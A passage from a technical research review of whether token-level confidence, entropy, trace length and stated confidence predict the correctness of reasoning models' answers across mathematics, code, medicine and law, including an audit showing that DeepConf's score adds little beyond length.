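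| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.150 |

Even among problems it got right, a model wrote more and gave less consistent answers on those that other models tended to fail. Mean token entropy was much less strongly related to difficulty. The difficulty measure is noisy, at least on HARP, where rankings from two separate groups of four models correlated at only 0.519. It also reflects difficulty for these particular models, since its correlation with human-derived labels was 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC.

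Difficulty affects token entropy less, but this does not make entropy a purer measure of correctness. In Zhou and colleagues' data, its within-problem AUROC was barely above chance and lower than that of self-certainty. Entropy averaged over a whole trace seems to carry little information about either correctness or difficulty.

A signal of difficulty is still useful for some purposes, such as deciding which problems to send to a stronger model. Bao and colleagues tested this with two small models, sending either 10% or 20% of the problems. Choosing problems by their consistency under rewording beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 points. Token entropy was one of the alternatives, but random choice was the best of them in three cases and solution length in the fourth.

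### Hesitant and committed steps

Models also express something like confidence in their wording, with phrases such as "so the answer" or "wait, no". *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) studied these phrases in 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks. It split each trace at sentences that start with a common three-word opening, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the openings into seven types without information about which traces were correct. The four "committal" types start a step, state a given fact, draw a conclusion or set a constraint. The three "reflective" types add a caveat, try a tentative idea or recheck a possible mistake.

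Lee and colleagues called a problem easy if more than two-thirds of the models solved it and hard if fewer than a third did. On easy problems, the share of committal steps exceeded the share of reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in right traces and by 7.5 points in wrong ones. Used alone, this gap separated right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.76. On hard problems, the gap was 30.4 points in right traces and 34.9 in wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance.

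On hard problems, right and wrong traces did differ in one way. Towards the end, the model leaned more heavily towards drawing conclusions over trying out ideas in wrong traces than in right ones, and the gap grew to 6.6 points. A model that sounds decisive late in a hard problem may have settled on an answer too early.

The result on easy problems probably overstates how well wording distinguishes a correct trace from a wrong one when both come from the same model. Most models solve these problems, so the wrong traces come disproportionately from weaker models, which may also write more hesitantly. Still, a signal that works on easy problems and vanishes on hard ones would be a problem for anyone using confidence to choose answers, because they have the most to gain on hard problems.

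### How much does length predict by itself?

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 traces per problem from four reasoning models with 32 to 670 billion parameters. On problems from three mathematics competitions, the shortest trace from Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter model was right 63.4% of the time, a random one 47.7% and the longest 28.9%. For the largest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%.

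Length also depends on difficulty. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, right traces averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 14,400 on the hardest third. Wrong traces averaged 13,700 and 15,800. A right trace on a hard problem was therefore longer, on average, than a wrong trace on an easy one, so length is a fair guide to correctness only when comparing traces for the same problem. Even then, right traces are not always shorter. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, the same model's right traces were slightly longer than its wrong ones (8,300 tokens against 7,800).

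Wrong traces seem to be longer because they contain more dead ends. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared ten reasoning models and found that the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than length did. Deleting the failed branches from a trace also raised accuracy, which suggests that they make the model's later reasoning worse. Similarly, Hassid and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" were more common in wrong traces. In almost all cases, this held even when they compared wrong and right traces of about the same length.

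How well length appears to predict correctness depends on which traces a study compares. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that the AUROC of length was within two or three points of that of stated confidence across ten datasets. They report that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has trained to reason at length, and that it remains useful after adjusting for difficulty. Althoubi disputes that this training is necessary. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 over eight models, averaging 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Difficulty probably explains much of these high values, since any model is likely to write more on a harder problem.

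At the other extreme, Lee and colleagues compared traces for the same problem and found that length predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.551. But the traces for each problem came from up to 12 models, and some models write far more than others whether or not their answers are right. The cleanest comparison is between traces from one model on one problem.

### The length audit

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) made that comparison for DeepConf, which scores a trace by its least confident window of 2,048 tokens. The paper used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, to generate 8,000 traces, 16 for each of 200 problems from MATH500 (the same subset of MATH) and 300 from GSM8K. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had already found that this model's wrong traces averaged about 5,500 tokens longer than its right ones for the same problem.

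Mallappa counted a trace as wrong if it hit the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer, but left these traces out of the AUROC because hitting the limit alone would have identified them as wrong. Only 31 problems from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K had both right and wrong answers to compare.

To test whether confidence helps predict correctness beyond what length already predicts, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the confidence score and the logarithm of the length, then fitted a line predicting the score from the length. The "length removed" figures below use only the part of the score that the line doesn't account for.

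| Ranking | MATH500 | MATH500, length removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | – | 0.636 | – |
| DeepConf's lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.486 | 0.625 | 0.520 |

On MATH500, preferring shorter traces beat DeepConf's score by 0.130 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.257). On GSM8K, the two were practically equal. With the effect of length removed, DeepConf's score was at chance on both benchmarks. The interval for MATH500 is wide (0.372 to 0.607), so a modest signal could remain, while the narrower interval for GSM8K (0.463 to 0.575) allows only a smaller one.

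Changing the window didn't solve the problem. An exponential average, which gives recent tokens the most weight, raised the AUROC on MATH500 to 0.684, still below the AUROC for length. On GSM8K, none of the alternative windows beat DeepConf's own.

### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

When a trace is scored by its least confident window, longer traces tend to score lower even if the model is no less confident overall. Suppose the average confidence of a window varies around 15 with a standard deviation of 1. A trace with one window scores 15 on average. If a trace has three independent windows, its lowest one averages about 14.2, and with ten it averages about 13.5.

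How far the minimum falls depends on how much the window averages vary. Mallappa used spectral analysis, which splits a signal into slow and fast fluctuations, and found that most of the variation in confidence was slow. A long stretch of low confidence can therefore fill a whole window, so averaging doesn't cancel it. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbors', averaging over 2,048 tokens would divide the standard deviation by the square root of 2,048, or about 45, and the lowest window would hardly differ from the rest.

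Mallappa checked this within single traces, so differences between right and wrong traces can't explain the result. The test took traces of at least 6,144 tokens and computed DeepConf's score for the first 2,048 tokens, then for progressively longer openings. By 6,144 tokens, the score had fallen by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift but keeps every value, reduced the fall to 0.15. An artificial signal with the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations but random timing fell by 1.10 and 0.75, more than the real one, so the drift alone is enough to produce the effect.

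This explains MATH500 better than GSM8K. About 75% of the answered GSM8K traces were shorter than one window, so DeepConf's score for each of them is just the trace's mean confidence. The score fell with length there mainly because longer traces had lower confidence throughout.

### Reflection words and what remains

Low-confidence windows also come from words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which Mallappa calls reflection words. Confidence dropped at these words to 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean on MATH500 and 1.0 below on GSM8K, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong traces, so its depth can't be used to tell them apart. Wrong traces did have slightly more of these words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH500 and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K.

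Lee and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,294 cases of backtracking in GPQA traces. It labeled 85.4% as rechecks of a single calculation or fact, and only 1.6% as changes of strategy. A dip in confidence at "wait" therefore rarely means that the reasoning model is changing its strategy.

One small signal remained after controlling for length. Confidence fluctuated more over periods of two or three tokens in wrong traces, and more over periods of about 18 tokens in correct ones. Mallappa suggests that correct traces may have a steadier rhythm, since 18 tokens is roughly the length of a short sentence or a step in an equation, but did not test this. A score that penalized the fast fluctuations had a length-controlled AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K. A trained combination of several frequency bands reached 0.601 on GSM8K but only 0.509 on MATH500. Adding the first score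 to length ranked traces no better than length alone.

None of this improved the final answers much. Voting among only the highest-scoring traces gave 89.0% to 92.0% accuracy on MATH500, depending on the score used, compared with 92.0% for voting among all the traces. On GSM8K it gave 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full vote, and no score was consistently better. There was little room for improvement on MATH500, because only 92.5% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 16 traces.

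### Stopping early without confidence

Mallappa also simulated early stopping on the finished traces. For each problem, four full traces set a baseline for confidence, and a detector could stop any of the other 12 whose confidence fell too far below it. One type of detector used a moving average with a threshold, as DeepConf does. Another, called CUSUM, kept a running total of how far confidence had been below the baseline, so a long shallow drop could trigger it as well as a short deep one.

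On MATH500, neither type of detector did as well as sampling fewer traces. With half the compute of all 16 traces, sampling fewer gave 90.0% accuracy and the best detector gave 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, sampling fewer gave 90.8%, CUSUM 89.4% and DeepConf's moving average 88.7%. On GSM8K, all of these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using 40% to 70% of the compute. The tests used only 200 and 300 problems, so differences below about a point mean little.

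Cutting every trace off at the same length was far worse, but Hassid and colleagues did well with another stopping rule that uses length. They ran up to ten traces at once, stopped them all when the first three had finished, and took a vote among those three. On the mathematics problems, this beat majority voting at every token budget for all four models. A fixed limit probably does worse because it cuts off the long traces that hard problems need, whereas waiting for three traces to finish allows more time for harder problems.

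### Is self-certainty independent of length?

Kang and colleagues say that self-certainty is largely unaffected by length. They plotted several confidence measures against the number of characters in each answer, using Llama-3.1-8B on LiveBench-Math, a set of recent mathematics problems. The other measures rose with length, while self-certainty stayed roughly flat.

This doesn't contradict the audit's main result. Self-certainty is an average over the whole trace, and an average has no built-in tendency to fall as the trace gets longer. Consistent with this, Mallappa found that among correct MATH500 traces, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest window but only −0.08 for mean confidence. On GSM8K, however, the correlation for mean confidence was also −0.50. After controlling for length, mean confidence also predicted correctness no better than chance on both benchmarks.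 So averages are not always independent of length, and even one that is may still not track correctness. The plot also mixes traces from different problems, so it can't show how length and self-certainty relate within one problem.

*U-Space* (2026) lengthened reasoning traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty. As the traces grew, some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, which the paper attributes to how each score combines its tokens.

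Another weakness of averages is that they depend on the kind of text in the trace. In Zhou and colleagues' data, self-certainty averaged 11.7 for tokens that are words or parts of words, 15.3 for punctuation and formatting, 16.4 for mathematical symbols and 19.5 for digits. A trace with more arithmetic and less explanation will tend to score higher, even if the model is no surer of its method. Giving the four kinds of token equal weight raised the within-problem AUROC of a related score, the logit gap, for four of the five models, but by at most 0.023.

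### How far the audit reaches

Controlling for length is a severe test, because length may itself be a sign of uncertainty. Devic and colleagues found that longer traces contain more high-entropy tokens, often words such as "maybe" and "wait". If uncertainty makes a model write more, subtracting everything length explains also removes some real information about confidence. The audit shows that DeepConf's score added nothing beyond length on these problems, not that confidence and correctness are unrelated. For a user the distinction hardly matters, though, since counting tokens is easy and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

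The audit's narrow scope matters more. Mallappa tested one small model, at one sampling temperature, on two mathematics benchmarks that it mostly solves. DeepConf's largest gains came from bigger models on harder competition problems, and the audit doesn't show whether those gains would survive the same test. There is reason to doubt it, since a longer trace has more chances for its minimum confidence to drop, and Hassid and colleagues found that shorter traces were more often right in large models too. Zhou and colleagues measured a within-problem AUROC of 0.615 for self-certainty in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they didn't adjust for length, so some of that result may reflect length.

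## In which domains and models does the link weaken or reverse?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, which is a poor guide to other subjects. Even in mathematics, some models are more confident when they are wrong. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks. They measured a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. Three of their cases show how much the link can vary:

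- For DS-R1-7B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right traces on GSM8K were clearly more confident than wrong ones.
- For LLaMA-3.1-8B on GPQA, right and wrong traces had almost the same distribution of scores, so confidence carried little information about correctness.
- For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems, the order reversed, and wrong traces were more confident on average.

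The table gives the accuracy of each model's most confident traces, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Most confident half | Most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| DS-R1-7B | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| DS-R1-1.5B | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.6% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.9% | 51.2% |
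| Gemma-7B | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The most confident tenth of traces was more accurate than the most confident half for six models, but much less accurate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Gemma-7B. Pathak and colleagues ranked each model's traces together across all problems in a benchmark, so some of these differences may come from which problems the confident traces belong to.

Many of Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces reach the right answer and then repeat themselves. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the confidence score without improving the reasoning.

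Equally accurate models can differ in whether higher confidence goes with better reasoning. DS-R1-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of MATH500 with greedy decoding. When another language model graded their reasoning, the most confident traces got the best grades for DS-R1-7B and the worst for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Mathematics, science, law and medicine

A fair comparison between subjects needs the same models and the same measure for each. Del and colleagues compare subjects this way for stated confidence, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. With eight traces, they average the stated confidence over the traces that gave the majority answer.

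| Questions | Stated, 1 trace | Stated, 8 traces | Vote share, 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.835 |
| MMLU-Pro business | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.763 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.776 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.754 |
| MMLU-Pro health | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.718 |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.707 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.900 |
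| MMLU-Pro history | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.666 |
| MMLU-Pro law | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 |

Within MMLU-Pro, the AUROC for a single trace ranges from 0.57 in law to 0.79 in engineering and business. All the questions are multiple-choice, so format can't explain the gap. Question difficulty could explain part of it, because each AUROC compares answers to different questions.

Del and colleagues suggest that confidence works best in mathematics because these models' RLVR training was mostly on mathematics. But that doesn't explain why confidence works as well in business as in mathematics, or why it works slightly worse on GSM8K than in health. Many of MMLU-Pro's business questions are calculations, so the divide may be between questions where a model can check its working and those where it has to recall a rule or a fact.

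Token probabilities also seem to predict correctness less well for factual recall. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) tested DiffusionGemma, a model that fills in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Low entropy, measured when the model settled on a token, predicted right answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.749. On factual questions the AUROC was 0.471 (95% confidence interval 0.383 to 0.544), but the test included only nine wrong answers, so it could easily have missed a weak link.

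In medicine, the strength of the link varies by benchmark. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) used the probability of a response's first token as the confidence score. The score's AUROC was 0.78 on MedQA but 0.46 on MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark. Chance level is 0.5, so the 0.46 may reflect either a slight reversal or chance. For a related score, the margin between the two most likely tokens, the paper reports an AUROC on MedXpertQA of 0.45 in one comparison and 0.506 in another.

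On MedXpertQA, the confidence score did not help decide when the model should look up documents, which was its intended purpose. Always looking them up gave 27.0% accuracy, looking them up at random gave 19.4%, and the best confidence-based rule gave 17.4%. Agreement among five samples was no better as a signal, because the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tried to improve on the raw signals by training separate networks to predict whether a reasoning trace was right. They collected 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, trained the networks on ten datasets and tested them on six others, covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The models' own stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.603.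 A network trained only on token-probability statistics averaged 0.639, less than the 0.672 of the best network, which used the text of the trace. Calibration was worst on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where for nearly all the methods accuracy barely rose with predicted confidence.

### Code

A program can be fluent at every token and still fail its tests. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) compared 17 uncertainty measures on four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The best measure usually differed across combinations of model and benchmark, and its AUROC ranged from 0.598 to 0.696. The AUROC of mean token entropy ranged from 0.524 to 0.639.

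On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use many software libraries, the link reversed for two of the four models. CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.956 in failing programs and 0.943 in passing ones. For QwenCoder, the figures were 0.920 and 0.897. The reversal was larger among the least confident tenth of tokens, where CodeLlama averaged 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones. DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder showed little difference between failing and passing programs.

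On BigCodeBench, keeping only the most confident quarter of CodeLlama's programs would have discarded every program that passed. The model passed 6.5% of the tasks, so a random quarter would have included about 19 passing programs. On MBPP+, however, filtering by confidence raised the same model's accuracy from 46.0% for all programs to 65.8% for the most confident tenth.

CodeLlama and QwenCoder also had the lowest pass rates on BigCodeBench, and confidence varied much more among their failing programs than among their passing ones. Some of the failing programs may have been easy to predict token by token, as empty templates or repeated lines are, which would produce this pattern. This is only a guess, but it would resemble what happened with Phi-4-Reasoning.

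Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang converted CodeLlama's average confidence on MBPP+ into a probability of passing. This cut the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast, from 0.459 to 0.248. Forecasting the overall pass rate of 46% for every program would give the same score (0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248), so the rescaled confidence was well calibrated but almost useless for distinguishing programs that pass from those that fail.

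Results look better for closed models that give users token probabilities. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested five models from Google and OpenAI on LiveCodeBench. The probability of the whole program had an AUROC of 0.761 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.729 for GPT-4o, but only 0.580 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score based on the single most uncertain token did better, at 0.77 to 0.80 across the models. Measures of whether several sampled programs behave the same way reached up to 0.87. All of these figures come from comparing programs written for different problems, so they probably partly reflect differences in problem difficulty.

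### Does advanced post-training create the link?

The link may also depend on post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, argue that entropy separates right from wrong reasoning only in models with advanced post-training, such as the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models. They measured mean token entropy in GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B on two years of AIME and on GPQA Diamond. Right answers had lower entropy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

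Cohen's $d$ here is the gap between mean entropy for right and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation. On GPQA Diamond, $d$ was between 0.72 and 0.82 for the three models. For Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model without this kind of reinforcement learning, mean entropy on the same benchmark was 0.242 for right answers and 0.255 for wrong ones. The difference was not significant ($d$ = 0.19, $p$ = 0.230).

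If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, $d$ converts to an AUROC by

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That gives about 0.69 to 0.72 for the reasoning models and 0.55 for Llama. Llama's result is compatible with any $d$ from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. It therefore rules out a separation as large as in the reasoning models, but not a modest one.

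The comparison can't show that post-training is the cause, because Llama 3.3 also differs from the other models in its architecture, size and training data. Entropy also seems to work less well on GPQA in general. On AIME 2024, the reasoning models had a $d$ of 1.56 to 1.95, about twice as high as on GPQA, although the GPT-OSS models got only about four AIME questions wrong.

Other evidence contradicts the strong form of the claim, showing that advanced post-training is neither necessary for the link nor enough to guarantee it. LLaMA-3.1-8B had no advanced reasoning training either, and its scores also overlapped on GPQA. But Kang and colleagues found that on MATH, its most self-certain trace was right more often than a random one. Ministral3-14B is a reasoning model, yet in tests by Iwase and colleagues, its wrong traces tended to look more confident than its correct ones.

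Pathak and colleagues also report that all the models whose reasoning quality rose with confidence had been trained with reinforcement learning. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, but the evidence may be weaker than that, because two of those models, DS-R1-1.5B and DS-R1-7B, were trained to imitate traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

### What post-training does to calibration

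*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could predict their own correctness better than chance. According to the review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), later work has mostly found that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why the link can weaken. Pretraining penalises a model for giving the wrong probabilities to the next token. The theory predicts that this also calibrates the model's distribution over whole answers, provided the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The prediction no longer applies after reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. It can also fail with chain-of-thought reasoning, since a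 model may not be able to tell in advance which answer a long calculation will produce.

Basic RLVR does not take the model's confidence into account. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B, with GRPO and thinking mode off. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Training improved reasoning accuracy, but a measure of overconfidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

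Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tied this effect more directly to entropy in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the mean log-probability of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities, whereas Pathak and colleagues found a reversed link for this model on SVAMP. So the same model can be more confident when right or when wrong, depending on the problems and how confidence is scored. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

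Jin and colleagues then repeated the training with an extra term that either lowered or raised entropy:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha H.$$

Here $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the usual objective, $H$ is the model's average token entropy, and $\alpha$ sets whether training favors higher or lower entropy, and how strongly. With $\alpha = -0.001$, which favors lower entropy, overconfidence was worse than with plain GRPO. With $\alpha = 0.001$ it was milder, and with $\alpha = 0.002$ milder still. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because every run used the same starting model and training method. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower AUROC, because the spread of the scores may also have shrunk.

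Very low entropy wasn't necessary for good performance. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy term during training to keep entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose higher than it did without the term.

Confidence can rise without changing how well it ranks answers. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two coding models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, the average token probability in failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, but the AUROC of confidence barely moved, from 0.523 to 0.509. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, yet its AUROC rose from 0.439, a slight reversal, to 0.565, a weak link in the right direction.

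*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that preference tuning and RLVR multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7 in models from the Mistral and Llama families. This increase doesn't show whether confidence still tracks correctness, because any model that becomes more confident about everything will make more confident errors, even if its right answers still score higher than its wrong ones. Training on confidence itself can also weaken the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On code, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that such training raised certainty equally for right and wrong solutions.

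The probability of the final answer alone is a particularly poor confidence score after a chain of thought. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that the answer token had a probability very close to 1 in almost all traces, whether the answer was right or wrong. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, and the model only has to copy it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models that take images as well as text.

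### Stated confidence in leading closed models

Outsiders usually can't see the full token distributions of leading closed models, so most studies ask these models to state their confidence. A stated rating is generated text, so it is a different quantity from the token probabilities of a trace. It can also vary with the wording of the request and the rating scale.

Confidence can also depend more on which answer the model has committed to than on whether that answer is true. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with factual questions it had answered wrongly. Replacing its answer with the correct one lowered the model's stated confidence, but replacing it with another plausible wrong answer had a comparable effect.

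In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their chances of solving a problem from 0 to 100% before trying it, and to rate their answer afterwards. The table gives the AUROC of each rating. The local facts set has 201 questions about regional news in Marathi, an Indian language.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
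|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Local Marathi facts | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

For GPT-5.4, ratings given after answering were most informative in mathematics and least informative for facts, much as Del and colleagues found for open models. The calibration error of Claude's ratings on logic puzzles rose from 0.341 before it worked through the puzzle to 0.472 afterward. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed calibration error by at most 0.051, so the weak results on local facts probably reflect missing knowledge more than language. Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model would normally use on a hard problem, so these results may not hold for long traces.

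Confidence ratings can also reflect how famous a subject is instead of what the model knows about it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight open and closed models factual questions along with a document that contradicted the right answer. The models typically rated their confidence 5 out of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, the ratings correlated only weakly with whether the model had known the answer beforehand (0.134, or about 2% of the variation). However, conflicting documents are an unusual setting, and a five-point scale can record only coarse differences in confidence.

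The clearest reversal in closed models comes from an even narrower test. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, with correlations between confidence and correctness of −0.14, −0.21 and −0.27. Claude Fable 5 had a weak positive correlation (0.12), and Lee detected no correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek V4.

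The study scored 3,225 responses, but they all concerned the same three texts, which Lee chose because the writers' styles didn't fit their ages. The 17-year-old's answer, for example, was the most formal of the three. A model that confidently applies a stereotype will be wrong on such texts every time, and repeating the test can't show whether it would also be wrong on others.

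## How much of reasoning depends on a minority of uncertain tokens?

Most of the scores so far average over every token in a trace, although the model is nearly certain of most of them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly uncertainty is spread across tokens, then tests whether reinforcement learning needs the confident ones. For the measurement, Qwen3-8B wrote more than a million tokens of reasoning on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for only 20%.

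If one token has a probability of 0.999 and another has 0.001, the entropy is 0.008 nats, which falls in the lower half of tokens by entropy. A 60/40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.673 nats, just high enough for the top fifth. The top fifth contributes at least 0.134 nats to the average entropy of the text, and the bottom half contributes at most 0.005.

### Which tokens are uncertain?

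Wang and colleagues averaged each token's entropy over all its occurrences, ignoring rare tokens. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included many words that link steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "because". Others introduced an assumption or a given fact, such as "suppose", "assume" and "given". The 100 tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, which the preceding text largely determines. *HTPO* (2026) repeated the analysis on another million tokens, from 500 questions, and found a similar pattern.

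*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found instead that "sqrt", "times" and line breaks were the most prominent among the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy. Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" stood out among the 1% with the lowest probability. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because the two come from different ways of counting. Averaging entropy for each word gives rare words as much weight as common ones, whereas a list of the most uncertain positions will contain many common tokens. Entropy also depends on the position rather than the word, so even "wait" can be nearly certain in some places.

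Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think these tokens send the reasoning down different paths. It is unclear whether most of them do, since *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning role.

### Changing the temperature of uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues first tested the role of these tokens without any training. They used one sampling temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest, and varied one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it for the rest. Raising it moderately for the high-entropy tokens improved accuracy, while raising it for the others could make the model write nonsense.

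Part of this result is simple arithmetic. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the two example distributions, this gives:

| Temperature | Confident position | Uncertain position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.969 and 0.031 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

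Lowering the temperature hardly changes a confident position, so it can't do much harm there. Raising it to 2 makes the unlikely token at a confident position about 30 times as common, and a long trace has thousands of such positions. At the uncertain position, the same change shifts only 5 percentage points of probability between two plausible tokens.

The drop in accuracy from lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens is more informative. It suggests that accuracy depends on some variety at those positions, but it doesn't show which of them matter.

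### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The main experiment used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Like GRPO, DAPO gives every token in a trace the same relative reward, $\hat A_i$. Wang and colleagues added a mask so that only high-entropy tokens contribute to the update. In simplified form, training maximizes

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\,\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

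Here $N$ is the total number of tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping this ratio limits how far one update can move the token's probability. The mask $\mathbf{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]$ is 1 for tokens with entropy of at least $\tau$ and 0 for the rest, and $\tau$ is set for each batch so that the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy get a 1. The other 80% stay in the trace as context but contribute nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's weights.

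They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem. Each cell below gives the result of training on all tokens, then on the top 20%.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |
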